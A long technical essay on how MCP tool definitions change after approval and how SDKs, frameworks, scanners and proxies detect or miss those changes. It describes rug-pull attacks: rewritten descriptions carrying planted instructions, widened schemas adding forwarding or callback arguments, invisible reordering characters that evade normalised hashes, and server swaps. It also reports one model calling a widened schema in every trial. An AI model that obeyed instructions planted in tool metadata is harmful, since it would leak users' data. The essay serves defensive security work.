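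The option is also easy to break by accident. The SDK keeps only one handler for each kind of notification, so if a developer adds another after connecting, perhaps to log tool changes, it replaces the automatic one without an error. The log would then show every notification while the agent kept its old tools.

### The Python SDK's stream and cache

The Python SDK works similarly. The developer opens a stream with `client.listen(tools_list_changed=True)`, receives an event when the list changes, and calls `list_tools` to fetch the new list. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* explains that the server does not replay events, so a client misses any change announced before its stream opened. The guide therefore recommends opening the stream before fetching the list.

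The two SDKs' guides give conflicting advice about what to do when a stream ends. The Python guide recommends reopening the stream and fetching again however it ended, because a server may close a stream in an orderly way just to reduce its load. The TypeScript guide's example reopens the stream only after an unexpected drop and treats an orderly close as the end. An application that follows that example could stop receiving notifications the first time a busy server closes the stream, and it would keep using its old list with no sign of a problem. The Python advice seems better for any agent that runs for a long time.

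The Python SDK also has a built-in cache, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. It is on by default, but it stores a tool list only if the server's freshness hint gives the list a lifetime. Servers that use the SDK set this lifetime to zero unless their developer chooses another value. A notification deletes the stored copy before it expires, but with the July 2026 protocol this works only while the application has a stream open. The application developer can also force a fetch with `cache_mode="refresh"`.

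The SDK keeps a tool list in this cache for at most 24 hours, even if the server specifies a week. Cursor's cache had no such limit. If a fetch fails after the list expires, the SDK reports the error and leaves the application to handle it, whereas Claude Code keeps using the tools it already has. But the 24-hour limit applies only to the SDK's copy. If the application fetched the tools once at startup and stored them in a variable, as many simple programs do, the model continues to receive those definitions until the program restarts.

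### Servers that send no notification

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) examines which parts of the MCP specification the ten official SDKs leave out. Of the 275 clauses it counts in the specification, it classes only 59 (21.5%) as unconditional requirements. The rest are recommendations, options or rules that apply only in certain circumstances, and SDK developers can skip many of them. One such clause recommends that a server announce changes to its tool list. At the time of the study, the TypeScript SDK could send this notification but the Python SDK could not.

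The missing notification mainly hurt honest servers, because their clients got no signal to fetch a corrected description. Yang, Bai and Lu treat the omission as a security hole, since a malicious Python server could rewrite a description without the client being notified. But the notification offers less protection than this implies, because a malicious server can withhold it whichever SDK it uses, and the SDKs don't compare the old and new descriptions by default when one arrives.

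The paper's totals also need careful interpretation. Its automated analysis, which combined conventional code analysis with a language model, found 1,270 omissions across the ten SDKs and labelled 1,265 of them exploitable. Because the label applies to nearly all of them, it does little to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones. The researchers estimated that about 14% of the reported omissions were false positives. Still, maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports the team submitted, so many of the gaps were real.

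The Python SDK now has a `notify_tools_changed()` function, which notifies every client that has asked to hear about tool changes, according to Model Context Protocol's current guide for Python servers. In the guide's example, the server's developer calls the function after enabling a new tool, so a developer who forgets the call presumably leaves clients with the old list. In TypeScript, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, registering a tool makes the server declare that it announces tool changes, and clients use that declaration to decide which notifications to ask for.

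### How frameworks handle the tool list

Frameworks differ in when they fetch the tool list by default. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a framework for building agents in Python or JavaScript, fetches it from every server each time the application runs an agent, according to OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)*. The weather server's new argument therefore reaches the model on the next run, even if the server sends no notification. Fetching from a remote server takes time, so the developer can turn on a cache, but OpenAI advises doing so only for tools whose definitions rarely change. With the cache on, the SDK reuses the list until the application calls `invalidate_tools_cache()`.

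The source code in OpenAI's *MCP Servers*, from an older version of the Python library, shows that the library returned its cached list unless that function had marked it as out of date. The library also opened its connection to the server without a notification handler, so a developer who wanted notifications to clear the cache would have had to modify or extend the library.

An older version of Pydantic AI, another Python framework, did not cache tools or subscribe to notifications. A note in its source explained that tools might change and that subscribing would add complexity. By December 2026, Pydantic's reference described a cache that is on by default and lasts until the server sends a list-change notification or the application closes its connection. After an upgrade from the old version, an agent that always used current definitions could therefore use stale ones, even if the developer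 changed none of their own code.

The new default can also miss changes. According to the same reference, a server on the July 2026 protocol can send the notification only while handling a request, so a change between requests doesn't clear the cache. The official SDKs avoid this by keeping a `subscriptions/listen` request open, which Pydantic AI apparently does not do. If the weather server's owner deploys a corrected description overnight while no agent is making a call, an application that keeps its connection open could use the old description all the next day. Pydantic recommends turning the cache off for servers that change their tools without sending notifications.

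Developers can also give Pydantic AI their own connection, set up with FastMCP, the client library it uses. Pydantic AI then doesn't install its notification handler, and only closing the connection clears the cache. FastMCP lets developers write a handler, but the example in its documentation only prints a reminder to refresh the tool cache. If a developer copied the example without adding a refresh, the printed message would record the change, but Pydantic AI would keep the old definition.

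Strands Agents, an open-source framework, can run on Temporal, a platform for long tasks that must survive crashes and restarts. Temporal's integration fetches the tool list before each call to the model, so an agent receives a changed definition on its next turn, even in the middle of a task. With caching on, the integration fetches the list once at the start of the task and uses it until the end. Caching protects the task from instructions that a server adds to a description partway through, but it also prevents the task from receiving corrections, and both effects grow with the length of the task.

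In version 0.39.0 of Rig, a Rust framework, developers can choose to use a handler that updates a shared set of tools after a list-change notification. The handler does not require developers to write code that inspects the new definitions, and any agent that uses the shared set can receive the change.

| Framework or SDK | When it fetches the tool list | Cache by default | What clears or replaces the stored list | Approval setting |
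|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK (undated documentation) | Each agent run | Off | A call to `invalidate_tools_cache()` | By tool name |
| Pydantic AI (December 2026) | When the agent first needs the tools | On | A notification, or closing the connection | None in its MCP component |
| Strands Agents on Temporal (undated) | Before each model call | Off | If on, nothing until the task ends | None in its MCP component |
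| Rig 0.39.0, with the optional handler | On connecting and after a notification | Keeps a shared set of tools | A notification | None in the handler |
| MCP Python SDK (undated) | When the application asks | On, but only for lists with a lifetime | A notification on an open stream, expiry within 24 hours, or a forced refresh | None in the client cache or stream |

These entries rest on documentation and source code. Ameur and colleagues ran the MCP Python SDK, but not the other four.

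### Approval settings in code

The OpenAI Agents SDK is the only one in the table whose MCP component has an approval setting. Developers can require approval for all tools, none, or particular ones. For example, `{"delete_file": "always", "read_file": "never"}` makes the agent pause before deleting a file but not before reading one. The setting identifies tools by name, as Claude Code's permission rules do, so it has the same weaknesses when a server renames a tool or expands what the tool can do. One of OpenAI's examples requires approval for `delete_file` and mentions no other tools, so if a server renamed that tool, the agent could presumably delete files without pausing.

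When the server runs through OpenAI's hosted service, a developer can also write a function that decides whether to approve each request. OpenAI's example approves a call if the tool's name is in a set called `SAFE_TOOLS` and otherwise refers it to a person. The set may have been accurate when the developer wrote it, but the example would not detect a later change to one of those tools.

In the same SDK, developers can better catch a changed tool with a filter function, which can examine each tool and decide whether to include it before the model receives the list. OpenAI's example again checks only names, hiding tools that start with `danger_` from a code-reviewing agent. But the function receives the tool itself, so it could also compare the description and schema with a saved copy and exclude any tool that no longer matches. Unlike an approval prompt, the filter would act in time to stop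 an attack like the one on WhatsApp.

### Tool lists already in a conversation

A developer can also let a model provider handle the MCP connection. With OpenAI's Responses API, which applications use to send requests to OpenAI's models, the application names a server, and OpenAI's systems fetch and call its tools. As of December 2026, OpenAI's guide describes how the API treats a tool list it has already fetched.

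On the first request, the API fetches the server's list of tools and adds it to the output as an item called `mcp_list_tools`. If the application includes that item in its next request, the API does not fetch the list again. OpenAI recommends keeping the item in every conversation because this makes responses faster. The developer could force a new fetch by leaving the item out.

Each conversation has its own copy of the definitions, which can become very old. Suppose one customer starts a conversation with a travel agent application on Monday, and the weather server changes its tool description on Tuesday. A second customer who starts on Wednesday gets the new description, while the first customer's conversation keeps the old one. If the application saves conversations and the first customer returns a month later, the model may still be using Monday's description. Both customers' calls go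 to the same live server, which could make a fault hard to reproduce.

Unlike with a reviewed snapshot in a ChatGPT workspace, nobody has to check a definition before a new conversation uses it. But the API does give the developer a record of exactly which tools the model received. An application could save the list from each new conversation and compare it with the previous one. However, by the time the application received the first response, the model might already have read a harmful description and, if calls ran without approval, acted on it.

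By default, the Responses API asks the application to approve each call before sending any data to the server. Each approval covers only one call, so it doesn't carry over if the tool later changes. A developer who trusts a server can skip approvals for all its tools or only for named ones, and that exemption stays in effect when a tool changes. OpenAI warns that servers may update a tool's behaviour unexpectedly, but describes no way to make an exemption lapse when they do. The first sample request in its guide turns approvals off for a public server that only provides documentation. OpenAI recommends keeping approvals on for sensitive data, but developers often copy a first example and change only the server address, which leaves approvals off.

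According to OpenAI, its Agents API discovers the tools, calls the server and returns the results to the agent, connecting from OpenAI's own systems by default. This saves developers from writing code to handle individual calls, but it also removes the step at which their own program could most easily have inspected the tool list.

### Generating definitions at build time

A developer can instead save a server's tool definitions in the project's source code. Vercel's mcp-to-ai-sdk, a command-line tool released in September 2025, does this when the developer runs it once against the server. The application then gives the model the saved definitions and contacts the live server only to call the tools.

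When the developer runs the tool again, any change to a definition appears as an edit to a file. With the weather server's new argument, the edit might look like this in simplified form:

```diff
 export const getWeather = tool({
   description: "Get the current weather for a place",
   inputSchema: z.object({
     location: z.string(),
+    forwardTo: z.string().url().optional(),
   }),
 });
```

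A reviewer can see that the tool has gained a web address, ask what it is for, and leave the line out if they don't like the answer. They can also delete tools that the application doesn't need, or rewrite a description that steers the model too strongly. They would see the added sentence about outdoor plans, which no approval prompt would have shown, as easily as the new argument. The project's history also records who accepted each change and when, which would help in an investigation.

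Static definitions also make approval by name safer, because the name refers to one definition until someone edits the code. If the approval rule is in the same project, a reviewer can reconsider the rule when reviewing that edit.

All this depends on somebody reading the edit. A server with 50 tools can produce a very long edit, and a team that regenerates its definitions automatically and accepts them unread gets only a record of what changed. The reviewer is also the application's developer, so users still have no say in whether the new argument is acceptable.

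The main drawback appears when the live server changes. A server that uses the TypeScript SDK checks each call against its current input schema. If an old call no longer fits, the server returns an error message as an ordinary result, and the model can try again. In Model Context Protocol's example, a tool for weather alerts takes a two-letter state code. A model that sends "California" gets an error that the text is too long, and can then send "CA". An agent can therefore sometimes recover from a stale definition without help, but not if the server now requires an argument that the generated schema doesn't allow.

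Renaming or deleting a tool is more disruptive. Calling a tool name that is no longer on the server raises an exception in the TypeScript client, and the application may stop if its developer hasn't written code to handle that. To fix this, the developer has to regenerate the definitions, review them, test the application and release it again. This might take an hour for a web service, but some copies of software that customers install themselves may keep calling the old name for months.

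Corrections to a description are delayed just as long, and they don't cause a failed call that would alert the developer. Vercel's AI SDK has functions that can report a changed definition, but the developer has to run them.

Generated files also work poorly with some servers. Like a reviewed snapshot, a file may contain only the tools that one account could see, and it fixes each tool's definition but not what the server does when the tool is called. If a server reveals more tools as a task proceeds, the application would miss them because it never fetches the longer list.

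These drawbacks are probably acceptable for an application that relies on a few stable servers and already goes through code review. Only the developer can examine a change before it reaches the model, and a change made as a code edit will appear in that review. A general-purpose assistant that lets users connect any server can't use this approach, because its developer doesn't know in advance which definitions to generate.

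## How software detects that a definition has changed

An assistant that lets users connect any server can't generate tool definitions in advance, but it can detect changes by keeping a record of the definition the user approved and comparing it with each definition it fetches later. That record is often a fingerprint, a short hash of chosen parts of the definition.

### Computing and storing a fingerprint

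In Python, a function that fingerprints a tool might look like this:

```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    chosen = {
        "description": tool.get("description"),
        "inputSchema": tool["inputSchema"],
        "annotations": tool.get("annotations"),
        "title": tool.get("title"),
    }
    text = json.dumps(chosen, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
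```

The function selects four fields, including the title, which some clients show in place of the tool's name. It writes them as one line of JSON, with the keys in alphabetical order and no optional spaces. It then passes that line to SHA-256, a standard hash function, which returns a string of 64 characters. The same line always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a different one.

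When the user approves get_weather, the client saves the string along with the tool's name and the server's identity. After each later fetch, the client runs the function on the new definition and compares the result with the saved string. If the strings match, the approval still applies. If they differ, the definition has changed. If the client has no string saved under that name, the tool is new or has been renamed. The client should make this comparison before it gives the tool list to the model, because a rewritten description can do harm as soon as the model reads it.

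A client has to identify a server by something the server doesn't control. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project that tests fingerprints, jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that reported the first one's name and offered an identical copy of an approved tool. The client treated the copy as approved when it saved fingerprints under the name each server reports for itself, but as unapproved when it saved them under the command that launches each server.

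A fingerprint shows that a definition changed, but not how. To show the user the difference, a client also has to keep a full copy of the approved definition.

### Why key order and formatting matter

The order of an object's keys and the spacing between them have no meaning in JSON. A routine library update might make the weather server list "required" before "properties" in its schema without changing which calls the tool accepts. A hash of the raw text would still change, so the client would report a change that makes no difference. Clients can prevent this by sorting the keys and standardizing the spacing before hashing.

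jkelly-dev1 tried 20 ways of computing a fingerprint on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones. When the fingerprint covered the whole definition exactly as it arrived, all three harmless changes caused false alarms. Sorting the keys and fixing the spacing removed one of them. Another went away when the program replaced references within a schema with the parts they pointed to. Neither step hid a harmful change.

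The last false alarm came from altered whitespace in a description. Normalising the text removed that alarm but also hid one of the harmful changes, which inserted invisible characters that make a description display in a different order from the one the model reads. The normalisation deletes these characters before hashing, so the fingerprint stays the same. It therefore seems better to normalise only the structure of a definition and not its text, even if reformatting a description sometimes causes a false alarm.

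### The Desktop Commander example

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, according to Ameur and colleagues, its execute_command tool took two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms`, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, which can be any text. In simplified form, with the keys sorted, the schema changed like this:

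```diff
 "additionalProperties": false,
 "properties": {
   "command": { "type": "string" },
+  "shell": { "type": "string" },
   "timeout_ms": { "type": "number" }
 }
```

Every old call still worked, but the agent could now choose which shell would interpret a command, and the same text can do different things in different shells. A rule about safe commands that a user had written with one shell in mind no longer determined what could run.

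Ameur and colleagues don't say whether the tool's description changed in the same release. Glama's *execute command*, a directory page for the tool in a variant of Desktop Commander, lists the `shell` argument under a description that doesn't mention a choice of shell. The argument could apparently be added without changing the description, but the page doesn't specify a version, so it doesn't show whether the description changed in 0.1.35. The table covers both possibilities.

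| What the hash covers | Result if the description stayed the same | Result if the description also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | No change | Changed |
| Input schema only | Changed | Changed |
| Whole definition | Changed | Changed |

A hash of the description would detect this update only if the developers also edited the description. Even then, a user who reread the description after the alert might not learn about the new argument.

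A hash of the schema, by contrast, detects `shell` but misses the weather server's added sentence about outdoor plans, because that sentence is in the description.

### Choosing the fields

FastMCP doesn't define a standard fingerprint, because the right fields depend on the application. Its guide is meant for systems such as routers and audit logs, and its basic recipe covers a tool's name, version and input schema. A developer using that recipe to defend against hostile servers would need to add the tool's description.

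jkelly-dev1's results show how much the choice matters. The figures below are for fingerprints with sorted keys, fixed spacing and resolved references, but without text normalisation.

| Fields in the fingerprint | Harmful changes detected, out of 8 | False alarms, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 |
| Every field that the SDK defines for a tool | 6 | 1 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 | 1 |

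The developer chose these 11 changes, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a fingerprint would work against real attacks. But in this test, fingerprinting more than the name and description improved detection without causing more false alarms.

A hash of a tool's name and description missed a change that added `x-mcp-header`, a setting introduced in the July 2026 revision of MCP. A server can attach this setting to an argument in the input schema, and over an HTTP connection the client then copies the argument's value into a header that intermediate systems on the network can read. If the argument is an access token, the token is exposed. Nothing in the change would prompt the model to refuse the call, and an approval dialog that shows only the description doesn't show the change to the user. A hash of the schema detects it.

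The project also tested whether models react to changes that a description hash misses. It made 120 calls, half to Claude Opus 5 and half to GPT-5.6 Terra, with and without five such changes. Most of the changes had no measurable effect. For example, an instruction planted in an unknown field didn't change which tool either model called. Fingerprinting these fields mainly protects the user, who might otherwise see a misleading title or miss a confirmation prompt.

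The widened schema was an exception. The tool gained an argument for a callback address, which defaulted to an outside address, and began to accept undeclared arguments. Claude Opus 5 refused to call it in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Terra called it in all six and passed an argument that the approved schema didn't contain, though it never filled in the callback address. There were only six trials per case, but the two models behaved differently every time, so a client can't count on the model to reject a dangerous schema.

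### Vercel's drift functions

In July 2026, Vercel added two functions to its AI SDK for detecting changed tool definitions. `fingerprintTools` returns a fingerprint for each tool, and `detectToolDrift` compares two sets of fingerprints. The release note, *ai@7.0.19*, describes the functions as a way to catch injected descriptions and widened schemas before the application passes tools to the model.

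Suppose an application saved a baseline when it had only the original get_weather. The server then adds an argument to that tool and publishes a second one, send_report. The check would look like this:

```ts
const current = await fingerprintTools(tools);
const drift = detectToolDrift(current, baseline);
// { added: ["send_report"], removed: [], changed: ["get_weather"] }
```

If a server renames a tool, the old name appears under `removed` and the new one under `added`. An application could use this to detect that the notes server has renamed `delete_note` to `remove_note`, which a deny rule for the old name would not block.

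The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash of the tool's description, input schema and title, according to source code shown in a comparison of package versions by the software security company Socket. The code sorts each object's keys before hashing but leaves lists in their original order, so a tool counts as changed if the server lists the same required arguments in a different order. If a developer supplies a function that generates the description, the fingerprint records only that a function exists, because the server doesn't control the function's output.

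The fingerprint doesn't include annotations. If a server relabels a data-deleting tool as read-only and changes nothing else, `changed` stays empty. This matters for any application that uses annotations to decide when to ask the user.

Vercel leaves it to the application to store the baseline and respond to a change. The developer has to decide whether the application blocks the tool, warns the user or does nothing, and write any code this requires. An application that computes a new baseline at every launch accepts any changes the server has made since the previous launch. It would have missed the change in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, where the harmful description arrived on the second launch.

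### mcp-scan and the removal of pinning

In its warning of 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs recommended storing a checksum of tool descriptions. Ten days later it released a scanner, mcp-scan, that did so, and called the feature "tool pinning" (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). The scanner, run from the command line, found the servers in the configuration files of clients such as Cursor, connected to them, fetched their tool descriptions and used hashes to detect changes.

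Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the resulting warning as W003, "Entity has changed", and says the change could be a rug pull. The README for *mcp-scan* 0.4.2 also describes a whitelist where a user could add a tool by its name and hash. Such a scan could only warn the user, and a client might load the new description hours before anyone ran the scan.

Ameur and colleagues' test showed that the hash covered only the description. It would therefore have missed Desktop Commander's `shell` argument if the description stayed the same. The scanner also used MD5, a hash function for which an attacker can construct two different texts with the same hash. An attacker who writes both versions of a tool's description could in principle exploit this, but leaving the schema out of the hash was the more practical weakness.

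The security company Snyk now publishes the scanner as Agent Scan. Ameur and colleagues found the pinning code in versions up to 0.4.5 and report that 0.4.6 removed it. The README for 0.4.5 had already dropped the whitelist command and the line about detecting changes through hashing, and the README for 0.4.6 gives no reason for removing the code.

Agent Scan still connects to servers and reads their tool descriptions, but it looks for signs of an attack in the current text. It runs some checks locally and sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for the rest. Companies can also have it scan employees' machines regularly and report to their security teams. A scan starts the local servers it examines, so the program now asks the user before launching each one.

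This approach can find a planted instruction in the first version of a tool, which pinning would accept. But if an update contains nothing the scanner recognises as suspicious, the user gets no warning that the tool differs from the one they approved. A careful user would want both checks, and mcp-scan used to provide them together.

### A proxy that blocks changed tools

A program that sits between the client and the server can do more than warn. In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released a beta version of one called mcp-context-protector. The user configures the client to start this program instead of the real server, and the program then starts or connects to the server itself. It uses MCP to communicate with both the client and the server, so it works with clients that don't check for changed definitions themselves.

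At first the program blocks everything. It doesn't even pass tool descriptions to the client until the user has reviewed them, according to Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). For this review, the program displays the server's general instructions, its tools and their arguments in a terminal. It makes control characters visible because a hostile server could use them to hide text. Once the user approves, the program saves the configuration to a local file.

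If a tool's description or arguments later change, the program hides the tool from the client and refuses calls to it until the user approves the new version. It treats new tools the same way. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server.

With the weather server, a new argument would remove get_weather from the model's list. In a ChatGPT workspace, the model keeps the old definition after the same change and continues to call the live server. Hiding the tool is safer because no call reaches the server's new code under an approval given for the old version. It is also more disruptive, because the user may discover the change only when the agent can't look up the weather, and must then open a terminal, review the update and restart the client.

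According to its README, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* compares server instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas, ignoring the order of tools and of their parameters. It compares configurations when it connects and whenever the server sends a list-change notification. The README doesn't mention a check when a client fetches the list without a notification, so the program may miss changes that a server makes mid-session without sending one.

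The proxy identifies a local server by the exact command that launches it and a remote one by its address. If the command changes at all, the proxy treats the server as new and blocks it until the user approves it. This would catch the kind of swap behind Cursor's MCPoison flaw, unless the attacker removed the proxy, which anyone who can edit the configuration file could do.

Trail of Bits contrasts its program with the Extended Tool Definition Interface, a proposed revision of MCP that uses signatures to show that a definition is authentic. The proposal would require the makers of both clients and servers to change their software and manage cryptographic keys. Signatures would stop an outsider from altering a definition, but a server's owner could presumably still sign a harmful update, so the client would still need to ask the user about new versions.

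### What a matching fingerprint can't establish

A fingerprint check can detect changes to a definition, but it can't detect a problem that was there from the start. If the weather tool's description contains a hidden instruction when the user approves it, every later check will pass as long as the description stays the same. All the malicious tools in Huang and colleagues' tests were of this kind. Users can catch such a tool during the review in mcp-context-protector, but only if they read the descriptions closely.

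A server can also spread a harmful change over several updates. Shen and colleagues list this gradual drift as a form of rug pull, with each step too small to cause alarm. A fingerprint check detects even the smallest step, but the user may approve each one because it differs so little from the last. Comparing the new definition with both the first and the most recently approved versions would make the overall change easier to see.

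The fingerprint may not cover everything the model reads. Vercel's functions, for example, cover tools but not the general instructions that a server can publish alongside them.

An input schema can also refer to a document at another web address. Editing that document changes what the tool accepts without changing the tool's definition. jkelly-dev1 tested this case, and all 20 fingerprinting methods missed it. A client can refuse schemas that contain such references, or fetch the document and hash it too.

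The client compares definitions only when it fetches the tool list, and under the July 2026 revision the server suggests how long the client may wait before fetching it again. In a simulation by jkelly-dev1, a client made a call every 30 seconds to a server that had changed a tool soon after approval. The server's freshness hint was five minutes, and the client took five minutes to notice the change, making nine calls in the meantime. When the client fetched the list at least once a minute, it made only one call before noticing. During the delay, the model kept the approved definition, but its calls went to a server that might already be running different code.

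A server can run different code behind an identical definition indefinitely. Shen and colleagues mention two examples, a backdoor in the server's own code and a compromised library that the server depends on. One of the attacks that Ameur and colleagues staged used a server that changed its behaviour but kept the same schema. It succeeded against every rule they tested, including one that requires new approval after any change to the definition.

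A client has to check what a tool does to detect a change that leaves its description and schema the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a method that sends test calls to a tool and compares the responses with those of a trusted reference. The method can distinguish two tools with the same description and schema, but only if they respond differently to at least one of the test calls. It also can't detect a server that steals data while returning the right answers.

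## How often definitions change and when to ask again

Once a client can detect a changed definition, its maker has to decide which changes to ask the user about. The client can ask about every change if changes are rare. But if they are common and nearly all harmless, users will learn to approve changes without reading them, including the dangerous ones.

### How often servers change their tools

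For *SchemaCaps*, Ameur and colleagues installed old releases of MCP servers and requested the tool list from each. They sampled up to 20 releases of each official or third-party server from January 2025 to September 2026. They obtained tool lists from 604 releases of 39 packages, which gave them 565 updates to compare.

These updates produced the 1,197 schema changes to existing tools. In 580 cases every old call remained valid, but 412 of those 580 also widened what the tool accepted. In 167 cases the server added an argument to a tool that had rejected undeclared arguments, and in 129 the tool began to accept arguments that its schema didn't name.

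Many of the 412 widenings probably matter little, because the count includes arguments such as a limit on the number of results. Ameur and colleagues therefore also looked for arguments that carry authority, meaning their value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes or how something runs. Two of them labelled 176 cases separately, and a third settled the 29 disagreements. They found that at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened such an argument. For example, Firecrawl, a web-scraping server, added a `webhookUrl` argument to a tool.

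The changes cluster in a few servers. Third-party packages account for 1,110 of the 1,197 schema changes. The researchers used a program to flag authority-bearing arguments by name, and it flagged 84 compatible changes, 62 of them in two servers. One of the two, which automates mobile phones, added a pair of file-path arguments to 37 tools. The sample also leaves out remote servers and isn't random. It shows that popular packages do widen their tools without breaking old calls, but it can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP servers in general.

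PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* covers the remote servers that *SchemaCaps* leaves out. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live in Claude or ChatGPT. Of these, 931 (37%) changed. Together they gained 1,686 tools, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the inputs of 664 tools. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24.

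PromptArmor sells monitoring for connectors, so it benefits if these changes look alarming, and it explains little about its method. One change every nine minutes would be about 6,700 in six weeks, but the categories it lists add up to fewer than 4,000. It also doesn't separate description rewrites that fix typos from those that give the model new instructions. OpenAI was still reviewing every change to a published plugin's tools at the time, so many of the ChatGPT changes had presumably passed a review before they went live. The counts are still a rough guide to volume. Even if the true figures were half as large, an administrator with a few dozen connectors would see changes every week.

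The largest and least direct study is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which used an August 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers. Of the 21,643 servers listed, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared successive versions of each server's general description, packages and remote addresses, and found that 51.1% of the 8,900 had changed at least one of these. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so this is not a count of changed tools.

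Kraishan classes 40.6% of the servers as having changed "silently", a label that covers any rewritten description under an unchanged name, including a corrected typo. Address changes are more relevant to approvals. Kraishan found that 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name while moving to a different host, and thinks most of these were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify users who approved the server under its old address.

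The same study searched for planted instructions in 69,027 tool definitions that its scanner recovered from public source code, and found none. Its pattern search would miss disguised instructions, and a server can send a different description from the one in its public code. Still, overt attacks like those Invariant Labs demonstrated appear to be very rare among listed servers. A user asked to approve every changed definition would nearly always be right to say yes, which makes it hard to keep paying attention.

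### Four rules for asking again

Ameur and colleagues counted how many questions a client would have asked about the 565 updates under different rules.

| When the client asks again | Questions about existing tools | Changes that pass without a question |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | None |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | Rewritten descriptions |
| When old calls would break | 617 | Rewritten descriptions, and the 412 widenings that kept old calls valid |
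| When the tool's authority might grow | 645 | Rewritten descriptions, and schema changes that only narrow the tool |

Each rule also produces 907 questions about newly added tools, and no rule detects new code behind an unchanged definition.

Asking for approval again when old calls would break relies on the test that software developers usually use to judge whether an update is safe to install. An approval needs close to the opposite test. Let S be the old schema and S′ the new one, and let [S] be the set of calls that S accepts. An update is backward compatible if [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning that the new schema accepts every call the old one did. An update can pass this test even if the new schema also accepts calls that the old one rejected.

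The authority rule checks inclusion in the opposite direction. It keeps an approval in force only if π[S′] ⊆ π[S], where π picks out the values that a call can give to the arguments that matter. The new schema must not allow those arguments any value that the old one ruled out. By default, every argument counts as one that matters, so a server can't avoid a new approval request by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name.

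Suppose `get_weather` gains an optional argument, `forward_to`, for a web address that also receives the forecast. A call with only "New York" still works, so the update is backward compatible. But the old schema forbade extra arguments, so `forward_to` had to be absent. Because the new schema also allows any web address there, the client asks the user again. Desktop Commander made a real change of this kind when it added a `shell` argument.

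Now suppose the server instead limits `location` to a list of 500 cities. The update is incompatible because calls that name a village used to work and now fail. But `location` could previously be any text, including those 500 names, so the tool can only do less than before, and under the authority rule the approval still stands. A client that asked for approval again only when an update broke existing calls would get both cases wrong. It would allow the web address without asking and interrupt the user about the list of cities.

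The rule also has to account for arguments that a call leaves out. If a tool for sending reports used to require a recipient and an update removes that argument, the schema looks smaller, but the server now chooses who receives the report. Ameur and colleagues' original rule didn't account for this. In a test on 600 generated changes with known answers, it silently kept the approval in 27 of the 330 cases where authority had grown, 24 of them because of a removed argument. The corrected rule missed none of these cases, but it triggered a new approval request for 123 of the 270 harmless changes, partly because it does so whenever a schema is too complex to compare reliably.

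The figure of 645 questions is uncertain. Ameur and colleagues fixed their plan before they extracted the tool lists, but didn't deposit it with anyone else. After seeing data, they refined the program that classifies changes and added the comparison with a schema-only rule. They also didn't study users, so they can't say how many of the 645 questions a person would have found pointless.

The biggest gap in the authority rule is that it ignores descriptions, even though models act on them. If the schema stayed the same in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the rule would have kept the approval without notifying the user. Description rewrites are not rare. The *SchemaCaps* sample included 807 with no accompanying schema change, and PromptArmor counted more description rewrites than input changes.

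A client could also ask about every rewritten description, but that would undo most of the reduction in questions. The 807 description and title changes would bring the total to roughly 1,450, and descriptions that changed along with a narrowed schema would add more. It seems more practical to ask the user only about a widened schema, where there is something specific to approve, and to hold a rewritten description until an automated check is complete, much as OpenAI now does for public plugins. That check would miss some mildly worded changes, but a tired user would probably miss them too.

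The authority rule can also miss a misleading annotation. It has the client ask the user again when a tool loses a read-only label or gains a destructive one, but not when a label change makes the tool look safer. For example, a server could add a read-only label to a tool that deletes files, which could stop VS Code from prompting. The rule should cover changes in both directions, or the client should ignore the server's labels when it decides whether to prompt.

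### Signed versions and the ETDI proposal

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), an early paper, makes the strictest proposal. Its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface is the signature scheme that Trail of Bits contrasted with its own proxy. A tool's provider would give each definition a version number and sign all of it, including the description, the schema and a list of the permissions the tool needs. Any change would require a new version and signature.

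When a client receives a definition, it first checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then looks up the version that the user approved. If the new version number is higher, the client asks the user to approve the new version. If the number is the same but the hash of the contents is different, it reports that the contents changed and asks for approval again. After each approval, it stores the new version and hash.

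In the sketch, the client logs a warning if a definition arrives with a lower version number than the approved one, but Bhatt and colleagues let the client's maker decide whether to allow it. A maker might allow it so that a provider can withdraw a faulty release, but a dishonest provider could then easily get around the approval by giving a harmful version a lower number, such as 0.9.

Unlike a plain fingerprint, a signature tells the client on first contact who published a definition. It offers less protection against a provider who turns hostile. In Bhatt and colleagues' own example, the provider of a wallpaper tool changes the server's code so that it also searches the user's documents and uploads files, but leaves the version number the same. ETDI can include a hash of the server's interface specification, but that would reveal the document search only if the interface changed too.

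ETDI would also prompt users as often as the strictest rule in the table, because even a corrected typo needs a new version. Bhatt and colleagues list the usability of repeated approvals as an obstacle, along with key management and adoption, but they don't estimate how often users would see a prompt.

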